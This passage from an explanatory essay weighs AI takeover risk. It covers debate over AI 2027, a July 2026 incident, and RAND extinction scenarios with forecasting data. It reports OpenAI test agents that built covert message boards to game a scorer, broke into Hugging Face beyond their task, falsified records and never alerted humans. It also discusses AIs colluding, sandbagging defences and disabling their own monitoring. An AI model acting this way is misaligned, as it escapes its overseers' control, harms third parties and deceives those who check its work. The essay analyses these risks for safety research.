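That chance is 27% with one route and peaks at 50% with four. A fifth route would reduce it slightly. The routes also have to be independent. The dozen biological weapons in *AI 2027* do not count as twelve routes if the same defence works against all of them.

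### What if both sides had advanced technology?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such defences are likely in the world that *AI 2027* describes. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) doesn't dispute that superintelligence may be dangerous, and he accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

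He begins with biology. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that tell people at once that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Each case of a disease as infectious as measles would then lead to only 0.8 others on average, instead of perhaps 15 in a population without immunity, and the disease would die out. Constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for an attack to spread unnoticed.

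This calculation assumes that nearly everybody has the defences. If cleaner air reached only half the places where people catch the disease, it would cut the spread by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Each case would then lead to about two others, and the disease would keep spreading. The figures also apply to existing diseases, not ones an AI had designed. Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. He claims only that a quick, complete victory for the AI is unlikely, and that a high chance of even partial failure could deter it from attacking.

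Whether it would depends on what failure costs the AI. Suppose Consensus-1 values complete victory at 100 and its comfortable position in 2030 at 90. If people could destroy it after a failed attack, failure would be worth 0, and by the earlier rule it would need a 90% chance of success to attack. But if it would still have most of the world's factories and robots after a failure, failure might be worth 80. It would then need only a 50% chance:

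(90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.5

Defences that help people survive therefore deter an AI much better if people can also hit back.

Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work. The AI must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks the first may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on the same supplier. He disagrees with the many pessimists who assume the other two cannot be met.

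Buterin expects defenders to win at hacking in the long run. Good programmers already leave fewer bugs per thousand lines of code than they used to, although his trend line comes from a survey he had an AI compile. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage at first, but once such tools were widely available, developers would run them before releasing software and leave attackers little to find. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

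A small difference in ability can still matter. Suppose a program has 100 serious bugs, and the defenders' AI has a 95% chance of finding and fixing each one, while the attacker's AI has a 99% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, about five bugs will be left for the attacker, who needs only one. If developers cut the essential code until it had a single bug, the attacker would have only about a 5% chance of finding a way in. Buterin's case therefore depends as much on making essential software small and simple as on having good AI.

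Buterin would counter AI persuasion by giving people AIs of their own. A brilliant persuader would then face a person with a slightly less brilliant adviser, ideally one that runs on the person's own device. He mentions a Taiwanese app that checks messages for rumours and suspicious links. This protection wouldn't need to reach everybody in time, because a fairly small group of politicians, officials and programmers makes the important decisions in *AI 2027*.

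However, Agent-5 succeeds more by earning officials' trust with excellent advice than by lying, and an honest adviser would usually have to agree with that advice. Officials would need to hear that relying on it is dangerous even when it is right. In the scenario, some people give them this warning, and they ignore it.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), an online discussion with other researchers. He agreed that reality would probably be messier than his scenario and could look more like a war than one clean strike. He also agreed that a rival superintelligence on people's side could prepare defences against any particular attack in time. But the race ending has no such superintelligence, because nobody learns how to make an AI loyal, and OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs are both misaligned.

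AI 2027 says little about what happens to the other AI companies. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2028 the leading companies buy them, partner with them or drive them out of business. This is a large assumption to leave unstated, because the "second-strongest AI" Buterin relies on would most obviously come from one of those other companies.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski objected that people would be asking AIs to invent and build their defences, and the best AIs would all be on the attacker's side. If a particular defence would stop the takeover, those AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

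The researcher Tom Davidson doubted that they could do this unnoticed. OpenBrain's employees could ask their AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo answered that plenty of people would like OpenAI to adopt reforms that limit its own power, yet when it doesn't, they can't agree on whether that is sinister. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defence projects while neglecting the few that mattered. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, pointed out that OpenAI would find it much harder to ignore the government and most of the public than a few campaigners. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI.

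Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had described the same problem two years earlier in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He expects AIs eventually to do most of the monitoring, law enforcement and fighting, with good AIs keeping bad ones in check. He thinks that even if things go well, AIs acting together will at some point be able to take over, and people's safety will then depend on those AIs not wanting to. He was unsure whether punishing an AI for bad behaviour would teach it to behave well or only to avoid detection.

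If all the most capable AIs are misaligned and work together, Buterin's defences mostly fail, because people have nobody trustworthy to build them. Good filters and secure software would help only if people had them before coming to depend on those AIs.

### The accomplice who talks

However, the AIs might not all work together. Finnveden expected several misaligned superintelligences to join forces against humanity and divide what they won. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. If even one did, it could expose all the others. People can also offer terms openly and back their promises with courts and contracts, whereas an AI plotting to break the law gives its accomplices a reason to doubt its word.

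A plot is harder to keep secret when it has more independent plotters. If each has an independent 10% chance of informing on the rest, the plot stays secret 81% of the time with two plotters, but only 35% of the time with ten. Copies of a single model would probably all make the same choice, so a million of them might count as only one plotter. Demski similarly argued that even hundreds of leading developers would all be training their AIs with similar methods and data.

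In *AI 2027*, only DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing in early 2028, because it would do the same if it could. It could warn humans, but it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead. The deal is plausible, but it is an assumption of the scenario. DeepCent's AI is much weaker than Agent-5, so it has good reason to fear that Agent-5 will cheat it later. One commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer a human offer of 80% of everything to an equal share with two other AIs.

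Finnveden supported offering deals but didn't expect them to reliably prevent takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if this would save humanity. Davidson replied that an AI might accept much less, and that a few people could make the offer without waiting for everyone else. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought people couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence, and that it would rig any tools it gave them for checking its honesty.

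People would also have to believe the informer. Finnveden thought that AIs might eventually accuse each other in terms too complicated for anyone to judge. Davidson hoped for simpler evidence, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself off its developer's computers. He conceded that an AI could avoid plots that were easy to explain, but this would limit its options. Exposure may not be enough. In *AI 2027*, the committee votes to carry on even after the safety team's warning reaches the front pages.

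### What a few months' lead is worth

If at least one highly capable AI is trustworthy, the result depends much more on how far it lags behind the leader. Kokotajlo fears that AIs defending people would lose if they were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because an attacker would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover.

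They disagree partly because a month can represent very different amounts of progress. OpenBrain's research peaks at about 50 times the normal rate in the autumn of 2027, when a three-month lead equals 12.5 years of ordinary progress in designing AI. A lead that large could be decisive if the contest depends on inventing something. But if defenders only have to install something they already know about, they are just three months behind.

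Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their forecasts more than once. *AI 2027* now explains in its foreword that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035 when they published the scenario, all later than the year in the title. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) records that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began in summer 2024, 2028 by April 2025 and December 2030 by January 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same three authors, then moved his median for fully automated coding earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

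Two other revisions matter more for this dispute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the turning point that the scenario places in December 2027 would come between spring 2028 and early 2029. The update also changes the authors' model to include the training an AI needs before it can benefit from better software, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. If progress were slower, each month of lead would give the leader less of an advantage, and people would have longer to install defences.

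The other revision concerns the number of companies. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a new scenario written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts two strong American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. This reflects the close competition between AI companies at the start of 2026. The gap is well within Kokotajlo's three months, although one month at 50 times the normal rate still amounts to about four years. Closer rivals would help people if one of them had a trustworthy AI or an AI willing to inform on the others, but otherwise they would only add more AIs plotting to take over.

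### Is attack cheaper than defence?

A trustworthy AI could be slightly behind a hostile one and still protect people if defence took far fewer resources than attack, but nobody knows whether it would. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* acknowledges that there are no historical examples, so most of what people believe about this comes from extrapolation, analogies and thought experiments.

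The answer probably depends on the kind of attack. A developer can send a bug fix to a billion computers at almost no cost, whereas somebody has to buy and install an air filter for every building. Computer security should therefore improve faster than biological security once good AI tools are available to everyone. But Kokotajlo pointed out that even if France had a power grid no AI could hack, it would still have to defeat the robot army that Consensus-1 had built with the combined industry of America and China.

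Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He would make people harder to harm instead of giving one authority the power to watch everybody and stop every threat, because a powerful AI could capture that authority and use it against people. Kokotajlo also prefers to protect people this way where it is practical. But societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks superintelligence is a similar case, so the most powerful AIs must be aligned even if less powerful ones might safely be misaligned.

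Despite their disagreement, Buterin and Kokotajlo both oppose relying on one dominant AI, think an "open source bad" attitude is becoming riskier, and expect defences to do better if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware to slow superintelligence down, and Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate its development together.

Even cheap defences don't help if nobody builds them in time. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots started encouraging those delusions, if defensive AI naturally keeps ahead of harmful AI. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures may be unrealistic to deploy quickly today. He is relying on future AI to make building things much faster, so people might have to trust AI with much of their economy before they could protect themselves from it.

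## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: AI agents against real defenders

Agent-5 and Consensus-1 are fictional, but in July 2026 hundreds of real AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills, and they were trying to find out how the test was scored, not to take over. The attack still left an unusually detailed record of how a large group of AI agents responded to obstacles and how long people took to notice it.

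### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

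Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of one another in a software repository they all used, and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board without permission between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

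Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting those flags, because OpenAI wasn't checking how they had been obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this. They spent days trying to fool the check, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer there.

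The agents badly misjudged the people who had set their test and still broke into a well-run company. This is more evidence against premise 2, that a plan needs good predictions to survive resistance. But the mistake also made the break-in pointless, since the agents didn't need a general way to fool the scorer and hadn't found one by 13 July.

### Who noticed what

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. They run from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. 44% of them took place on Saturday 11 July, based on the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The dates below come from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face.

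| Date | What the agents did | What the defenders noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of OpenAI's software repository and scanned its research network | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | OpenAI found the break-in and rebuilt the repository, which erased the message board |
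| 7–8 July | Set up new message boards | OpenAI had allowed testing to resume |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Neither company had stopped them |
| 13 July | Took control of OpenAI's repository again | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | Later agents found the message board and used it | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
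| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise its own agents, and it had received its first alert two weeks before that. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a worried customer. It recognised the agents when its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could identify the attacker until they shared their evidence.

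Staff missed the alerts mostly because they misinterpreted them. In June, they correctly traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, but judged that it could continue. In early July, they found and repaired a serious break-in, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realize that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, though detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one.

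Speed mattered more than surprise. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. The last action that Hugging Face recovered came about 46 hours after the first of those commands. To stop the agents from spreading, its staff would have had to react more than three times as fast, over a weekend. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the test, and in that time the agents read 956 stored passwords and keys.

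The defenders also had some luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some unrelated process shut them down. The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### AI on the defenders' side

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with the help of AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts through the company's security data to pick out real threats, and several signals together revealed the attack. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. In hours instead of days, the agents reconstructed the timeline, identified which passwords the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

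At first, though, the best commercial models refused to help. The analysis required giving them large amounts of real attack code, and their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The attacking agents were running with OpenAI's filters turned off. Hugging Face wrongly guessed that the attacker was using either a hijacked commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one.

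METR's investigators had the same problem. OpenAI's filters interfered with their analysis until the company gave them an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This gives some support to Buterin's hope that people will defend themselves with AI only slightly weaker than the attacker's. GLM-5.2 wasn't the strongest model available, but it was good enough, and Hugging Face could use it freely. However, Hugging Face is an AI company with its own specialists and computers. One reader of its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could do the same, and another replied that a few desktop machines could run the model. A hospital would also need somebody who knew how to use it. And the AI helped most after the attack, when taking hours or days over the analysis would no longer have given the agents time to spread.

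### What the agents did when something blocked them

OpenAI interrupted the agents' communication once before the attack, when it rebuilt the repository on 6 July and erased their messages. Within a day of the first new agents starting, some had found a different way to leave messages in the same repository. About five hours later, another agent set up the board that became the main one, without knowing about the earlier one.

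The new agents had no memory of the old board, so they weren't carrying out a plan to restore it. OpenAI found that its models had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and thinks this made the idea more likely to occur to them. The rebuild closed one route but left the agents with the same habit and the same impossible tasks, so they didn't have to predict OpenAI's countermeasure to get around it.

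Hugging Face's lockout on 13 July had more effect. In the examples METR gives, the remaining agents didn't seem to realise that people were fighting back. One assumed that its access had expired, another that the server was overloaded or under maintenance, and both decided to wait. A third told the others that its stolen password no longer worked and that this line of attack was no longer possible.

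METR searched the agents' written reasoning for signs that they anticipated defenders. The agents often planned ways around automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. They rarely thought about hiding from people. A few described harmful changes to Hugging Face's files in innocent terms, and one considered keeping a method off the message board in case the affected service fixed the flaw. METR warns that its search could have missed better-hidden examples.

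The agents weren't much better at predicting machines. They hoped to exploit the waves of restarts in their working environments, and several confidently but wrongly forecast when the next wave would come. Eventually the agents switched from forecasting to an adaptive plan, when one of them set up a system that automatically recorded each restart as it happened.

The agents could also keep going after losing some of their number to failed experiments, whereas a human team that lost a member each time would soon have to stop. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, so that others could learn from the result. After one tried a risky procedure and never reported back, others warned the whole board not to repeat it. The first method of breaking into Hugging Face only let agents read files, so hundreds of them looked for a better one, and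 one agent found it about 11 hours later.

An attacker with a thousand helpers normally has to worry that one of them will talk. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. But METR found only three to six that even considered alerting a human, and none that did. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that nobody would do so was about six in a million:

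0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

Either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or their choices weren't independent. Both are likely, since nearly all of them ran on one model. This supports Demski's worry that hundreds of similar AIs may offer little more protection against a plot than one. But some agents also thought they had no way to contact anyone, and an easy way to report misbehaviour might have led at least one to use it.

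### How close was it to something worse?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, was more alarmed by the attack than she had expected to be. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) compares it with the cheating AI models did six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test so that it passed. She feels that the attack was more than halfway from that kind of cheating to a full AI takeover.

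The route Cotra has in mind starts inside an AI company, where agents keep a hidden operation running on the company's computers, weaken the systems meant to find it, and recruit newer models as the company builds them. The company hands more and more of its work to AI until the agents control it in practice. By then, governments and armies may depend on its products. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up such an operation within six months of the attack. She is less sure that people will get another warning this clear, because future agents may hide better.

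One reader listed ways an AI might then seize power, such as advanced weapons or a robot coup, and thought most of them would remain out of reach for those six months. Another pointed out that Cotra's prediction for that period covered only the hidden operation. A third doubted that "rogue" was the right word for systems trying very hard to finish a task.

OpenAI describes the attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. In later experiments, the instructions and software from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. Those products do have more safeguards, but OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to call the combination rare. Its agents had used improvised message boards since May, and they set up two separate ones on 8 July.

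"More than halfway" is an impression that nobody has a way to measure. The agents showed that they could cooperate in large numbers, work on a shared goal for days and get into systems that professionals had secured. They showed much less of the patience and effort to deceive people that Cotra's route also requires. She thinks they could easily have shown both if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer. That may be true, but the attack didn't test it.

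METR's investigation also had important limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so it didn't cover the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, and METR had no access to the main model. METR's researchers had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and METR can't rule out that it misled the researchers on purpose. About 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, although the falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests.

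The investigation did not establish why the models behaved this way or whether they would have done worse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to answer both questions after such incidents, work that could take weeks or months. Without those answers, it is hard to tell whether the agents didn't cause greater harm because they were unwilling to or because it wouldn't have helped them with the test.

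### Did it work as a warning shot?

The attack had some of what a useful warning shot needs: it was real, it was plainly the work of AI, and it did limited damage. But for five days the public didn't know whose AI was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported only that an unidentified AI agent system had carried out the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

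The companies acted first. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes, any day of the week. OpenAI withdrew the test and on 25 July stopped all work with the experimental model. It has since cut its research systems off from most of the internet and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR and three other organisations would place assessors inside the company.

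Anthropic looked for similar problems in its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, calling the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI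 over safety incidents* (October 2026).

Legislators have been slower. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). One, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Hugging Face would be an obvious example of such a party. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

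We can't attribute all of this to the attack, because other incidents came to light in the same months. The warning has clearly changed how companies run their tests, and it has given courts and legislators a concrete case to argue about. It hasn't led to a binding federal rule or ended the misbehaviour. In October, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

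### A network with nobody defending it

Models have also become much better at hacking since July. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, imitated a company with strong security, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168 per attempt, so a thousand attempts would cost about $168,000.

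The models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error initially gave them more access than intended. Most importantly for the question of human unpredictability, nobody was actively defending the network by watching for intruders, changing passwords or disconnecting servers. The obstacles therefore stayed the same, and the models could retry whatever failed without having to avoid detection.

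Noisy attacks are risky against real defenders because any action could alert them. Suppose each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack had an independent one in 10,000 chance of alerting somebody. The chance of the whole attack going unnoticed would be only about 17% (0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰). A model that has to avoid detection must work more slowly or give up some of its methods, and the institute's test doesn't measure how much that would reduce its success.

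But once defenders notice something, they must also act on it before the attacker finishes. Hugging Face's staff locked the agents out about a day and a half too late to stop them from spreading. A more informative test would put a security team on duty in the same simulated network, without telling the models how the team would respond, and compare how long the models need to finish the attack with how long the team takes to stop them.

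## RAND's scenarios and the forecasting tournament: what this means for estimates of extinction

Taking over a company's network is still very far from killing everyone on Earth. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could do that if it tried. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove the hypothesis wrong. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors didn't count as extinction.

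### Nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases

The team thinks a nuclear attack would probably not kill everyone. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would be cataclysmic, but there are too few to hit everybody directly or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease is a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But the team concluded that a combination of diseases could probably be almost 100% lethal and that an AI could spread them around the world quickly, although the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

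The last scenario was geoengineering, or deliberately changing the climate. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But factories can make greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. If an AI got them to make enough without international monitors noticing, it could leave people nowhere to live.

So the hypothesis held up for nuclear weapons, but not clearly for the other two scenarios. Vermeer calls all three immensely challenging and says that none could happen by accident, but he doesn't rule out extinction. An AI might also combine methods, which could kill people who would have survived any one of them.

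According to the team, an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. a goal of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society collapsed.

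Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. People have some control over whether that happens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarises the study as finding that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at present, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

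Unpredictability plays a small part in these scenarios. The main obstacle to the disease scenario is that communities would isolate themselves, which Vermeer considers inevitable. An AI could predict that response perfectly and still have trouble infecting an island that turned every boat away. Inventiveness would matter more against geoengineering, because warming takes time and somebody might find the factories. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases, none of which depends on surprising the AI.

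### An AI that already has control

In a reply to the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such dangers, objected that the RAND team had given no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods that people already know about. Its more important objection was that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' roughly 9 million people, or about one in 7,800, and the country surrendered. Once an AI had control, the Observatory added, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

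The Dutch example makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already invaded, so the bombing was only part of what forced the surrender. The Dutch could also hope that other countries would eventually free them, as they did in 1945. People who had lost the whole world to an AI would have no allies elsewhere, and if they expected that, they might fight for longer.

Even so, the reply changes what the list of four capabilities means. An AI with lasting control would already run the important physical systems. It would have much less need to hide, and it could take as long as it liked to build the machines it needed to manage without people. Only its goal would remain in doubt. People would also have to hold out for longer, and an island that might turn boats away for a year probably couldn't do so for a century. The obstacles the RAND team found are therefore most serious for an AI that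 tries to kill everyone before it has taken control. In *AI 2027*, people lose control more than two years before the killing starts.

But even with unlimited time, an AI might never go after a few thousand islanders if they posed no threat and had nothing it could use.

### The tournament

The best-known attempt to quantify these possibilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other risks such as nuclear war. They made forecasts alone, argued in teams, and then revised their forecasts.

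Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) gives the forecasting tournament's definitions. A catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of people within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left, so an AI would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million.

Forecasters who correctly predict human extinction can't be rewarded afterwards. The tournament's organisers therefore rewarded participants for persuasive arguments and, on the long-range questions, for accurately predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method they call reciprocal scoring.

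| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same question, counting only people who answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if general AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

General AI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a similar degree. The last two rows come from the later survey, which only 23 AI experts answered. Its questions didn't define extinction or require that AI be the cause.

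In the table, the superforecasters who answered the later survey had a median forecast of 0.225% overall but 1% if general AI arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views could put the chance of general AI by 2070 at no more than about 23% (0.225 / 1). Yet according to Alexander, most participants thought general AI likely by 2100. The medians may come from different people, and the survey may have prompted some participants to reconsider. But few of them seem to have calculated their forecasts from a chain of probabilities.

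Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between superforecasters and experts. Their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight, even though participants could earn money by changing other people's minds.

### Fighting back and hiding

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and two teams gave arguments close to the one from unpredictability. One team, discussing whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity, thought people would be "rather motivated to find ingenious ways to stay alive". Another imagined an AI trying to take over mines, robot factories and the supply of computer chips. That team listed six nuclear-armed countries with serious military capabilities, and wrote that a forecaster had to allow for "any and possibly all of these powers" trying to stop the AI.

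The military argument is mostly about strength. Even if an AI knew exactly what every navy would do, it would still have to defeat the navies or keep them from acting. The argument about ingenuity, however, depends on people finding defences the AI hasn't prepared for. Both are reasons to think a takeover attempt would fail.

The teams most often argued instead that some people live too far away to kill. About two million people live in the Sahara. Uncontacted tribes have about 10,000 members in total, twice the tournament's threshold. One team compared such people to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they are no threat to it.

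This argument would hold even if the AI won easily, so it is a reason to lower the estimated chance of extinction after a takeover, but not of the takeover itself. If an AI ruled the world forever and left 6,000 people alive in a rainforest, that would count as survival in the tournament.

The superforecasters' median for a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, more than five times their figure for extinction, so they apparently expected most such disasters to leave survivors. Alexander suggests three ways that could happen: people might win a war against the AI, an AI with no plan of its own might help terrorists make a biological weapon, or an AI might defeat humanity and let people live. Human inventiveness would explain people's survival only in the first case, and in the third they would be disempowered.

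### How far to trust the forecasts

Some participants later complained about the quality of the discussion. One recalled that only about a third of the group had joined in. Another said someone had rated an event more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also met many superforecasters who suspected that recent progress in AI was just hype.

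The experts may have been biased in the other direction. Of the experts, 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants also received a list of seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and may have hesitated to stray far from that figure. The general public's answers certainly depend on how the question is asked. In a survey connected with the tournament, the public's median estimate was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another.

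Participants who were better at guessing other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. Nobody knows whether the same skill helps people predict events a century away, but if it does, that is a reason to trust the lower estimates. The superforecasters did especially well at guessing one another's views, perhaps because many of them already knew each other.

The superforecasters' predictions about AI progress have fared badly. They expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. By 2023, a leak suggested that OpenAI had spent $63 million training GPT-4, close to the experts' forecast of $65 million. The superforecasters also didn't expect an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, until 2060. The experts expected this by 2045, and Alexander thought in 2023 that GPT-4 was already very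 close to passing.

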